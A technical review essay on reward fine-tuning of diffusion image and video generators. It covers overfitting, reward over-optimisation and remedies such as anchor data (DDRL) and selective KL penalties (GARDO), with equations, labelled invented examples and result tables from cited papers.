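# Dataset size and diversity as a defence against overfitting in reward fine-tuning of image generators

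## How reward fine-tuning works and the ways it overfits

Reward fine-tuning is a late stage in training an image generator. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. They then train it further so that its pictures score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which pictures people prefer. Researchers adapted the idea from language models around 2023, and human raters often prefer the results to the original model's pictures. But if the training goes too far, the improvement may hold only for the text prompts in the training set, or the score may rise while the pictures get worse. Researchers call both problems overfitting, and the standard remedy is more data or more varied data. Whether that works here depends on which data developers add and which problem they want to prevent.

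### Diffusion models and reward models

The generators in question are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small denoising steps. In pre-training, a program takes a picture, mixes in a random amount of noise, and has the network estimate that noise from the spoiled picture $x_t$, the caption $c$ and the noise level $t$. The denoising loss is the squared error of the estimate:

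$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\theta$ the network's weights. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 50 steps. The text prompt guides each step. Flow-matching models, which are closely related, move from noise to picture along a deterministic path. This matters for only one family of the methods below.

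A reward model takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built one of the most widely used. They took prompts that real users had typed, had annotators rank four to nine pictures for each, and split the rankings into 136,892 preference pairs over 8,878 prompts. A preference pair is two pictures for one prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. Training then minimises

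$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x^+, c) - r(x^-, c)\big)$$

where $x^+$ is the preferred picture, $x^-$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. Only differences between pictures for the same prompt enter this loss. One could add a constant to every score for "a cat" and leave the loss unchanged, so a higher average score on one prompt than on another need not mean better pictures.

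ImageReward is a fairly rough gauge of human preference. On held-out prompts, it picked the image people preferred in 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a separate set of 40 prompts.

### The objective

Write $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the fine-tuned model produces picture $x$ from prompt $c$, and $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the same thing in the original model. Reward fine-tuning tries to maximise

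$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\, r(x, c) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The objective is the average score of the pictures the model makes from prompts drawn from the prompt set, minus a KL penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from the original's. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added the penalty because a model trained on reward alone "may overfit to the reward" and lose the skill it started with. The probability of a finished picture is intractable because very many noise paths lead to it, so they penalised an upper bound on the KL divergence, the sum of the divergences at the separate denoising steps.

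Several well-known methods set $\beta$ to zero and rely on stopping in time. That choice has a consequence one can read off the formula. Without the penalty, a sufficiently flexible model does best by producing the single top-scoring picture for each prompt, every time. With the penalty, the best distribution is

$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

which is the original distribution tilted towards high reward. In both cases the best answer for one prompt does not depend on which other prompts are in the set.

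### Four families of method

Reward-weighted likelihood is closest to ordinary training. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, generated pictures with the existing model, collected good-or-bad labels, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then fine-tuned the generator on pictures it had made, multiplying each picture's loss by its reward so that better pictures had more influence. In a single round, the model can only learn to imitate the best of what it already produced. More rounds don't necessarily improve it. Xu and colleagues used human judges and real users' prompts to test RAFT, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own high-reward pictures. Its win rate against the original model fell from 50% after one round to 31% after two and 21% after three.

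Because a reward model is itself a differentiable network, back-propagation can compute how a picture should change to raise its score and carry that gradient back into the generator's weights. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, stops at a random late denoising step, predicts the finished picture from there, and sends the reward gradient back through that one step. DRaFT, which Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), runs the sampling to the end and sends the gradient back through the last K steps. They found K = 1 the most compute-efficient, because gradients tend to explode over long chains. On one aesthetic score, their fastest variants were over 200 times faster than a policy-gradient method. The same gradient also pushes the generator directly towards any flaw that raises the score.

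Policy-gradient methods treat the reward model as a black box. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, described denoising as a sequence of decisions with one payoff at the end. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute, and the update raises the probability of every step on the way to a high-scoring picture:

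$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

DDPO first normalises rewards per prompt, subtracting the prompt's own average reward and dividing by its spread. DPOK is much the same but adds the KL penalty. Since 2025 many researchers have used a variant that makes a group of pictures for one prompt and scores each relative to the rest of its group. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, including Flow-GRPO, which brings the approach to flow-matching models. Deterministic sampling gives such a method too little variation to learn from, so Flow-GRPO replaces it with a random process that has the same distribution of pictures at every noise level.

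Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. One solves the formula for $p^*$ above for the reward and puts the result into the reward model's loss. The unknown normalising constant cancels, because both pictures in a pair share a prompt, and what remains is a loss on the generator alone:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x^- \mid c)}\right)$$

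Training makes the preferred picture more probable, relative to the original model, than the rejected one. For diffusion models these probabilities are again intractable, so Diffusion-DPO uses a bound instead. According to Lamba and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO's developers fine-tuned the generator SDXL on more than 851,000 preference pairs from the public Pick-a-Pic collection.

### Where data enters

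Reward fine-tuning uses three kinds of data. Preference pairs train the reward model or, in DPO, the generator directly. Prompts determine what the generator draws during training. Anchor data are captioned images on which developers continue to apply the ordinary denoising loss, to preserve what the model has already learned about images. Lee and colleagues used anchor data because a set of model-made images has limited diversity, "which can result in overfitting". ReFL uses all three: the 136,892 preference pairs behind ImageReward, a prompt set from a public log of user prompts, and a pool of 625,000 captioned web images. Each ReFL training batch held 64 examples for the reward loss and 64 for the denoising loss.

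"Dataset size" is ambiguous in reward fine-tuning, and it is most misleading for the online methods, back-propagation and policy gradients, which generate new pictures at every update instead of using a stored set. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of DDPO, writes that in this setting "we no longer have training data", only the model's samples and their rewards. These methods still need prompts, however. One DDPO run scored about 50,000 pictures generated from the names of 45 common animals, or roughly 1,100 pictures per name. The model had no fixed pictures to memorise because each one was new, but it saw the same prompts repeatedly. The 45 prompts therefore correspond to dataset size in ordinary machine learning. For DPO and single-round reward weighting, the phrase keeps its usual meaning, the number of stored pictures or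 pairs.

Using newly generated pictures makes a difference even when the number of pictures stays the same. Fan and colleagues trained a reward-weighted method on 20,000 pictures from the original model and DPOK on the same number of newly generated ones, with one prompt per model. DPOK reached higher rewards, and human raters preferred its pictures for both quality and match to the prompt. Fan and colleagues suggest that online training makes more use of the reward model's ability to generalise, because it scores what the image generator currently produces. But as the generator's output changes, it also produces more kinds of pictures that the reward model scores wrongly.

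### Four failures

The most familiar failure is a generalisation gap, where the same reward model gives higher rewards on training prompts than on unseen ones. Black and colleagues looked for this gap after training on the 45 animals by tracking the aesthetic score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and chairs. The improvement carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects.

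In reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Black and colleagues trained a model to match prompts such as "six turtles". A vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description fitted the prompt. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead: one image had "sixx ttutttas" in large letters above eight turtles. This failure occurs on the training prompts themselves, not just on unseen ones. It can also arise from less obvious flaws in the reward, because any reward model overrates some pictures and underrates others, and a search for the highest scores finds a disproportionate number of the overrated ones. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to the effect in language models.

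The usual ways to limit over-optimisation have little to do with data. Clark and colleagues trained on one reward model, HPSv2, and checked the results with another, PickScore. They compared the KL penalty, early stopping, and scaling down the LoRA weights, a small set of added weights that were the only ones they trained. Scaling worked best; it multiplies those weights by a number below one after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original.

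Models can also lose fidelity or variety. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls the loss of recognisable content "semantic collapse" and the loss of variety "diversity collapse". It measures semantic collapse with several preference scores, and diversity collapse by the average perceptual distance between pairs of generated pictures. Another common measure of fidelity is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. FID is a poor guide to human preference. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by FID and by human choice, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.09.

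Researchers disagree about what causes collapse, but they are describing different failures under one name. Clark and colleagues saw models converge on very similar high-reward pictures and took this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of maximising expected reward, whatever the reward. That seems right about the loss of variety, since the unpenalised objective favours one picture per prompt even under a perfect reward model. It is also consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that pictures still collapsed when they tried to blur the reward by randomly switching off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic scorer. But maximising expected reward does not explain the misspelt turtles, because a correct counter of turtles would have given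 that picture a low score.

Lastly, the reward model may already have overfitted before anyone uses it to fine-tune a generator. Xu and colleagues saw this while training ImageReward. The network quickly fitted its training pairs and its accuracy suffered, so they froze 70% of the layers of the pre-trained network they had started from. An overfitted reward model has learned accidental patterns in its preference pairs, and training a generator against it optimises the generator for those patterns.

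### Splitting the gap

A little bookkeeping keeps these failures apart. Let T be the average reward on training prompts, U the average reward on unseen prompts, and V the true quality of the pictures on those same unseen prompts, all on one scale. Then

$$T - V = (T - U) + (U - V)$$

The left side is how much the training score overstates the model's quality. T − U is the generalisation gap, and U − V is how much the reward model overrates the pictures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as true reward minus measured reward, so U − V is this gap with the sign reversed, averaged over unseen prompts.

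The following numbers are invented. Suppose a large panel of people rates pictures from 0 to 100, the reward model predicts the panel's rating, and the original image generator scores 50 on all three measures.

| Invented run | T | U | V | T − U | U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts | 80 | 66 | 58 | 14 | 8 |
| 50,000 prompts, same reward model | 76 | 75 | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| 50,000 prompts, better reward model | 74 | 73 | 69 | 1 | 4 |

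In this example, going from 50 prompts to 50,000 nearly closes the generalisation gap. Measured reward on unseen prompts rises by 9 points, which would look like a clear success on its own, but the panel's rating rises by only 2. Most of the added reward on unseen prompts comes from the reward model overrating images, which the generator has now learned to exploit on all prompts. A better reward model is needed for higher scores to reflect better images.

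Adding prompts directly reduces T − U. If the prompt set held every prompt that users will ever type, in the right proportions, T and U would be equal. A large random sample comes close to that, and a change to the weights that raises the reward on only a few particular prompts adds little to a large average. This argument doesn't involve V. The reward model is the same function however many prompts it scores, so the picture it most overrates for "a cat" stays the same when "a toaster" is added to the prompt set.

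Prompts can still affect U − V indirectly. Some exploits raise the reward only on certain prompts. Writing a number into the picture, for example, helps only on counting prompts, so the model is less likely to learn it from a broad prompt set. Other exploits work on almost any prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a human-preference score led to garish, over-saturated colours, and a broader prompt set gives no obvious protection against that. With a fixed number of updates, adding prompts also means fewer visits to each, so what looks like protection may only be less optimisation per prompt. Adding prompts can even make overfitting worse if they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data and it scores them less accurately.

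Measuring the three terms takes some care. Training prompts may simply be easier than the unseen ones, and a reward model's scores are not strictly comparable between prompts in any case, so the fair comparison is between *gains* over the original model on each set. V needs human raters, who are expensive. Many experimenters use a second reward model as a stand-in. Clark and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer this way: their models did well on a different prompt set and "fairly well" under a different reward model. The stand-in is only as good as its independence. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one of each pair with a visible defect such as a duplicated limb, and ran eight existing reward models on them. The best scored 68%, counting ties as half, and two did worse than a coin toss. Two reward models with the same blind spot will agree that nothing is wrong. (The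 generator in their training runs was not a diffusion model, but this test concerns the reward models alone.)

T, U and V don't measure variety. Each is an average over single pictures, so a generator that produces the same excellent portrait every time for the prompt "a woman" can get full marks on all three.

### Size and diversity

The number of prompts is a poor measure of their range. Lee and colleagues used 2,700 prompts, but built them by combining objects with counts, colours and backgrounds, as in "Two blue dogs in the forest". A larger template, with a hundred animals, a hundred colours and a hundred places, gives a million prompts from three hundred words or phrases, but none for a logo or a portrait in oils. Training on nearly all of them would give a very precise estimate of the template's average reward. The generalisation gap would be close to zero on unseen prompts from the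 template, but could still be large on the prompts users type. U depends on which unseen prompts are chosen, so a small reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were used.

Diversity can also vary while the number of prompts stays fixed. Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 candidate prompts for annotation from the user log with an algorithm that uses a language model to compare prompts and picks a varied set, rather than at random. In their own comparison, reward weighting won only 40% of match-ups against the original model on real users' prompts, although it had worked for Lee and colleagues on templated prompts. Xu and colleagues suspected that the wider range of prompts had exposed weaknesses that the template hid. That is plausible but not established, since they also blamed the way the method weights bad pictures, which it never fully discards.

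Separating the effects of dataset size and diversity would require varying the range of prompts while holding their number fixed, and then the reverse. Going from 45 animal names to a hundred thousand user prompts changes both, and usually also changes how many times each prompt is used in training.

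## Adding unlabelled and pre-training images to the fine-tuning data

In February 2023, Lee and colleagues made an early case that narrow data cause overfitting in reward fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a popular open image generator, on its own images, the model followed prompts better but produced less realistic images. They therefore added more images from the same generator and captioned images from the web. Both additions restored some of the lost realism, and neither lowered the reward. This is good evidence for mixing in other images, but weaker evidence that variety caused the improvement, because several things changed at once.

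### The loss and the data

The training loss is the sum of a reward term and an anchor term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{model}}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

The reward term is the reward-weighted likelihood on the generator's own images, $D_{\text{model}}$. The anchor term, weighted by $\gamma$, is computed on the captioned images, $D_{\text{pre}}$, and does not use the reward. Both terms use the denoising loss in place of $-\log p_\theta$.

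For the reward term, Lee and colleagues combined 25 objects with 9 colours, 6 numbers and 8 backgrounds to make 2,774 prompts. They generated 27,528 images for labelling and used about 23,000 of them in training. They also added 16,000 unlabelled images, which the reward term uses in the same way as the labelled ones because the reward model can score them. The anchor images were 625,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, after an automatic aesthetic scorer had filtered out the less attractive ones.

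Training ran for 10,000 updates with 256 images per term in each, or 2.56 million draws per term. Each generated image was therefore drawn about 66 times and each web image about 4 times. If the run on labelled images alone kept to the same schedule, it drew each of its 23,000 images about 111 times.

### How much each addition recovered

Lee and colleagues measured fidelity by FID on captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. They measured reward on 120 prompts, half of them about objects that the labelled pictures did not contain, such as wolves and roses. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that a labeller would call the picture a good match for its prompt.

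| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Lost fidelity recovered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.97 | – | 0.43 |
| Labelled pictures only | 26.59 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Labelled and unlabelled pictures | 21.02 | 44% | 0.79 |
| Labelled, unlabelled and web pictures | 16.76 | 78% | 0.79 |

Training on the labelled pictures alone raised FID by 12.62 points. Adding the 16,000 unlabelled pictures reduced that increase by 5.57 points, and then adding the 625,000 web images reduced it by another 4.26, which left the final model 2.79 points worse than the original. The unlabelled pictures gave the larger reduction in points, but the web images were added second, when there was less to recover, and removed 60% of the remaining increase, compared with 44% for the unlabelled pictures. A run with web images and no unlabelled pictures would have settled which helps more, but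 Lee and colleagues do not report one.

Adding the unlabelled pictures raised the reward from 0.69 to 0.79, as one would expect if the model had been overfitting to a small set of pictures. Adding the web images improved fidelity but left the reward at 0.79, so it did not measurably improve the match between picture and prompt.

Another of their experiments supports the view that overfitting, not the reward model, caused most of the damage. They had the original model generate 16 pictures per prompt and kept the four with the highest reward, without any fine-tuning. Raters judged that these matched the prompt much better, with no loss of fidelity. So the reward model did not give ugly pictures the highest scores, at least among those the original model would normally make. The damage appeared only when they used the same rewards to change the generator's weights. However, picking four pictures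 out of 16 is mild selection, and a long training run optimises much more strongly for high scores.

### Size, diversity and the kind of loss

The gain in the table row for added unlabelled images looks more like an effect of dataset size than of diversity, although Lee and colleagues describe the ablation as a test of diversity. The unlabelled images came from the same generator and the same templated prompts as the labelled ones, so they added more versions of subjects such as two green dogs on a table, but no new subjects. They clearly increased the number of images, from 23,000 to 39,000, and therefore changed how often each one came up in training.

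Adding the web images changed several things at once. There were far more of them, they covered far more subjects, and they were real pictures with captions mostly written by people. They also entered the loss through an anchor term that does not depend on the reward. Any of these differences could account for the better FID. One could separate them by using 16,000 web images instead of 625,000, using 625,000 pictures of dogs, or putting generated pictures into the anchor term. The paper includes none of these runs, so it has no comparison at equal size or equal diversity.

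FID also favours the web images, because it measures closeness to real pictures and the anchor term trains the model on such pictures. The score would probably improve somewhat even if people saw no difference.

The reward column is also of little use for judging quality. Lee and colleagues scored the 120 prompts with the same reward model they trained against, and the average combines T and U, the rewards on training and unseen prompts, so we can't recover either gap from it. Human raters judged only the final model. They strongly preferred its match to the prompt, but slightly preferred the original model's fidelity. On fidelity, a two-thirds majority favoured the original in 15% of comparisons and the final model in 10%.

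Even with all the added images, the final model sometimes made over-saturated pictures, duplicated objects, or produced very similar pictures for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspected that the over-saturation came from the labelled set, where similar pictures had received good marks. If so, the error was in the reward, and adding web images could reduce its effect but not correct it. More human labels might correct it, and Lee and colleagues found that the reward model became less accurate when they halved its data.

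### Anchor data as a forward KL penalty

Researchers continued to use anchor data. ReFL trains on web images alongside its reward loss, and Pinterest's system, trained on 1.5 million user prompts, also keeps a pre-training loss. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this practice and tested it on a much larger scale, using a method they call DDRL.

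Their argument starts from a weakness in the usual KL penalty, which compares the fine-tuned model's noise estimate with the original model's at each denoising step as the fine-tuned model generates an image. As reward training changes the fine-tuned model, its partly denoised images become so unlike the original model's training data that the original's estimates are unreliable. A low penalty then no longer guarantees a normal-looking image. Small differences at each step can also add up over the whole denoising process. Ye and colleagues trained a video model with a penalty ten times heavier than in their main comparison. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through training, but later videos still filled with noise textures.

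The usual penalty also does not fully protect variety. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of language models, points out that the penalty punishes a model for producing things the original rarely would, but not for dropping things the original did well. If a generator draws the same excellent, typical dog every time, the penalty for losing all the others is bounded.

Both problems come from the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, an average over pictures from the fine-tuned model. The forward KL is an average over a fixed set of reference pictures:

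$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta]$$

$q$ is the distribution produced by adding noise to a reference image step by step. The first expectation does not depend on the model's parameters, so it does not affect training. The second is a sum over denoising steps. Each step compares two Gaussians of equal variance, so its term reduces to the squared distance between their means, which is the squared error in the noise estimate up to a weight. Minimising the forward KL is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary denoising loss on the reference images, apart from a constant and the weights on the steps. Lee and colleagues' anchor term was already a forward KL penalty, though they did not describe it that way.

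The penalty now applies to noisy versions of real or at least ordinary pictures, which are the kind of input a diffusion model has had plenty of training on. It also grows without limit if the model can no longer produce some of the reference pictures.

Replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL moves the optimum, however. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which is about language models, works out where it goes. The best distribution is no longer the original tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$ but

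$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{\beta\, p_{\text{pre}}(x \mid c)}{\lambda - r(x,c)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Take an invented case with two kinds of picture. The original model draws the plain kind 90% of the time and the flashy kind 10% of the time, the flashy kind scores one point more, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the reverse KL the plain kind nearly disappears, at 0.04% of the output. Under the forward KL it keeps about 9%. So the forward KL preserves much more of what scores badly, but it is no guarantee against collapse, since a larger reward gap or a smaller $\beta$ would shrink that share towards zero.

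Ye and colleagues wanted to keep the original optimum, so they transformed the reward. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[-e^{-(r(x,c)-Z)/\beta}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$$

Setting its derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x \mid c)}{\mu + e^{-(r(x,c)-Z)/\beta}}$$

They chose the constant $Z$ so that $\mu = 0$ works. This gives $p_{\text{data}}\,e^{(r-Z)/\beta}$, the usual exponential tilt applied to the anchor data's distribution instead of the original model's.

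Because of that substitution, the anchor images in this formula affect how quickly the model changes and also determine what it finally learns to generate. If the anchor images for a prompt are varied, the optimal outputs are varied too. A collection full of glossy stock photographs would pull the model towards glossy images, regardless of which images the reward model scores highly. Real images can also contain things that the original model almost never generates, which a penalty for moving away from the original model would discourage.

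The algorithm that Ye and colleagues ran differs from the one in the proof. It omits the exponential transform, to keep its rewards on the same scale as those of other methods, and uses each picture's reward relative to its group. Its optimum should therefore be closer to the plain forward-KL optimum. Judging by the two kinds of picture above, this may not be a drawback, but the theorem does not cover the algorithm they ran.

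DDRL also differs from the earlier recipe in its prompts. Lee and colleagues used templated prompts for the reward half of each batch and web captions for the anchor half, which mostly protects what the model can do on other prompts. For each prompt, DDRL generates a group of samples to score and applies the denoising loss to a reference picture for the same prompt. The anchor therefore acts on the same prompts as the reward, which is where over-optimisation happens.

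### DDRL on video and images

In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of NVIDIA's video model Cosmos2.5, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, against two video reward models, using roughly a million GPU hours in total. They compared DDRL with the original model, with Flow-GRPO, and with DanceGRPO, a similar policy-gradient method that has no KL penalty. Fifteen people then voted on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each one.

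The pattern is clearest for the 2-billion-parameter model on text prompts, with a reward that averages visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. DanceGRPO raised the reward most, from 0.408 to 0.715, while DDRL raised it to 0.604. Voters still preferred DDRL's videos to DanceGRPO's by 10.5 percentage points, and to the original model's by 22.9. This may be because DanceGRPO's score for matching the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50, even though it gained a lot on visual and motion quality. DDRL gained less on those two, but its prompt score rose to 1.76. Flow-GRPO, which uses a KL penalty, ended with the same average reward as the original model.

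DDRL won all 24 such comparisons across the two models, two rewards and two kinds of input, by margins of 3.1 to 22.9 points. If the votes, about 9,600 in total, were spread evenly, each comparison had about 400, few enough that a margin of 3 or 4 points could easily be luck. Winning all 24 is harder to put down to chance. Half the voters were authors of the paper, and the blinding only partly makes up for this, because someone who has watched hundreds of these videos may recognise a method's style.

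Ye and colleagues used little data, with no more than 8,000 different examples in any run. The main runs, at 16 prompts per iteration for 128 iterations, would have needed about 2,000. They doubled the length of training without losing voters' approval, but they never varied the size or diversity of the anchor set. The training prompts also came from the same distribution as the test prompts, so the experiments measure over-optimisation but barely test for a gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. NVIDIA used the method in its released model, and its technical report, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), credits a diffusion loss on the fine-tuning data with reducing reward hacking.

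The image experiment was smaller, but it comes closest to a control that the 2023 ablation lacked. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested text into pictures, rewarding accurate lettering, and used pictures generated by the original model as anchor data. These pictures added no outside information, and many of them had the text wrong.

All three methods improved spelling accuracy, from 0.566 to 0.846 with DanceGRPO, 0.845 with Flow-GRPO and 0.823 with DDRL. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO did so partly by simplifying the pictures, with big centred captions on plain backgrounds. Voters preferred DDRL's pictures to DanceGRPO's by 53 points and to Flow-GRPO's by 22. Three reward models not used in training also scored DDRL's pictures higher. For example, the ImageReward score fell from 1.13 to 0.80 with DanceGRPO and 1.03 with Flow-GRPO, but was 1.14 with DDRL.

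So anchor data can work without containing anything new. The anchor data here had no real photographs and no wider range of subjects, so the protection must have come from the anchor loss or from some other difference between the methods. DDRL's accuracy was about two points lower, so it had optimised slightly less. Flow-GRPO, unlike DDRL, also used classifier-free guidance in training, which exaggerates the difference between the model's estimates with and without the prompt. However, the original model produced DDRL's anchor images with guidance switched on, so some of the benefit may have come from the new model learning the look of guided images.

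Ye and colleagues did not measure diversity, though there are theoretical reasons to expect more of it with DDRL. They also take the scores from the other reward models as a sign that DDRL preserves diversity, but those scores are for single pictures and can't show a loss of diversity across pictures.

### GARDO: penalise less, reward variety

In the same month, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) did almost the opposite in *GARDO*, adding no data and applying the KL penalty to fewer pictures. They argue that the penalty is needed only where the reward is wrong. If the reward model and a human would agree on which of two pictures is better, the penalty just wastes training time.

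One cannot observe directly where the reward is wrong, so GARDO looks for disagreement. Two small reward models score every picture alongside the one in use. For each picture the method computes

$$U(x) = w\big(r(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big) + w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ is the share of other pictures in the batch that it beats under a given reward model. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward and only 20% on the other two has a $U$ of 0.75, and is probably exploiting something. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest $U$.

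GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model after 100 updates, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how much it can change in total. To encourage variety, when a picture scores above its group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image-recognition network DINOv3. Near-duplicates of a good picture therefore receive little advantage. Pictures below average get no such bonus, because otherwise the generator could be rewarded for making strange pictures.

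He and colleagues also tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using text rendering and GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. HPSv3 in the table is a preference model they did not use in training.

| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
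| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The left three columns show results from training on text, and the right three show results from training on GenEval. Without a penalty, the model learned the task but lost quality and variety. An ordinary penalty preserved both but slowed learning. GARDO learned nearly as fast as the unpenalised model and lost much less quality and variety. Variety depended heavily on the bonus. Without it, diversity after GenEval training was 19.98, lower than the original model's.

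The diversity gain is weak evidence because the score uses DINOv3, the same network used to compute the bonus during training, so it was likely to rise whether or not people would see more variety. He and colleagues also report gains on ImageReward and an aesthetic score, but those two models were used to select which images to penalise. HPSv3 is a fairer measure, and the ordinary penalty scores higher on it than GARDO does on both tasks. The methods were compared after equal numbers of steps, not at equal task scores, so we don't know how the ordinary penalty would have compared once it too had reached 0.95. The evaluation included no human raters.

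Reward models often give similar pictures of one prompt almost the same score. Per-prompt normalisation divides by that tiny spread, which turns meaningless differences into large updates. Dropping the division, without using any penalty, raised diversity on the text task from 18.15 to 19.37 and lowered accuracy by one point.

The counting experiment tests generalisation most directly. He et al. trained on prompts with one to nine objects and tested on ten and eleven, where the original model succeeded about 1% of the time. GARDO and the unpenalised model both reached 0.77 on the training task, but GARDO scored 0.38 on ten objects and 0.18 on eleven, compared with 0.28 and 0.15 for the unpenalised model. The generalisation gap therefore differed between two models with the same training data and the same training score. A model trained with a strong KL penalty did worst, scoring 0.41 on the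 training task and 0.09 on ten objects.

That last result is the best argument for GARDO's moving reference, because staying close to the original model is a handicap when that model can hardly do the task. Anchor data generated by the original model would presumably have the same drawback, while real photographs of ten objects would not. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Outside comparisons

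Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DDRL and GARDO directly in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Z-Image, a recent generator, on four rewards, with an ordinary light KL penalty as the baseline. The quality score below is MUSIQ, which rates an image without using the prompt.

| Trained on | Reward: KL | Reward: DDRL | Reward: GARDO | MUSIQ: KL | MUSIQ: DDRL | MUSIQ: GARDO |
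|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.758 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 65.5 |
| PickScore | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.749 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 57.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 | 0.330 | 0.271 | 73.6 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Three rewards combined | 1.456 | 1.384 | 1.233 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 57.6 |

DDRL scored slightly lower on reward every time. It improved image quality under two of the rewards and lowered it under the other two. In the HPSv2.1 run, MUSIQ fell, but prompt alignment on a separate benchmark rose from 80.4 to 83.5. GARDO came last on both measures in every row, which is hard to reconcile with the results in its own paper.

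Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and people rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. GARDO has several thresholds that might need resetting for a new generator. DDRL's anchor images came from a different model, Qwen-Image-2. By the theory above, DDRL's target is then a tilted version of *Qwen-Image-2's* output, so its gains in quality may come partly from imitating that model.

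The paper's own method uses no anchor images. It uses a frozen copy of the original model to nudge each prediction in the direction that classifier-free guidance would have pushed it. It had the highest MUSIQ score under all four rewards, between 73.8 and 76.6, and kept most of the reward. If this result holds up, the original model already contains much of what anchor images protect in these runs.

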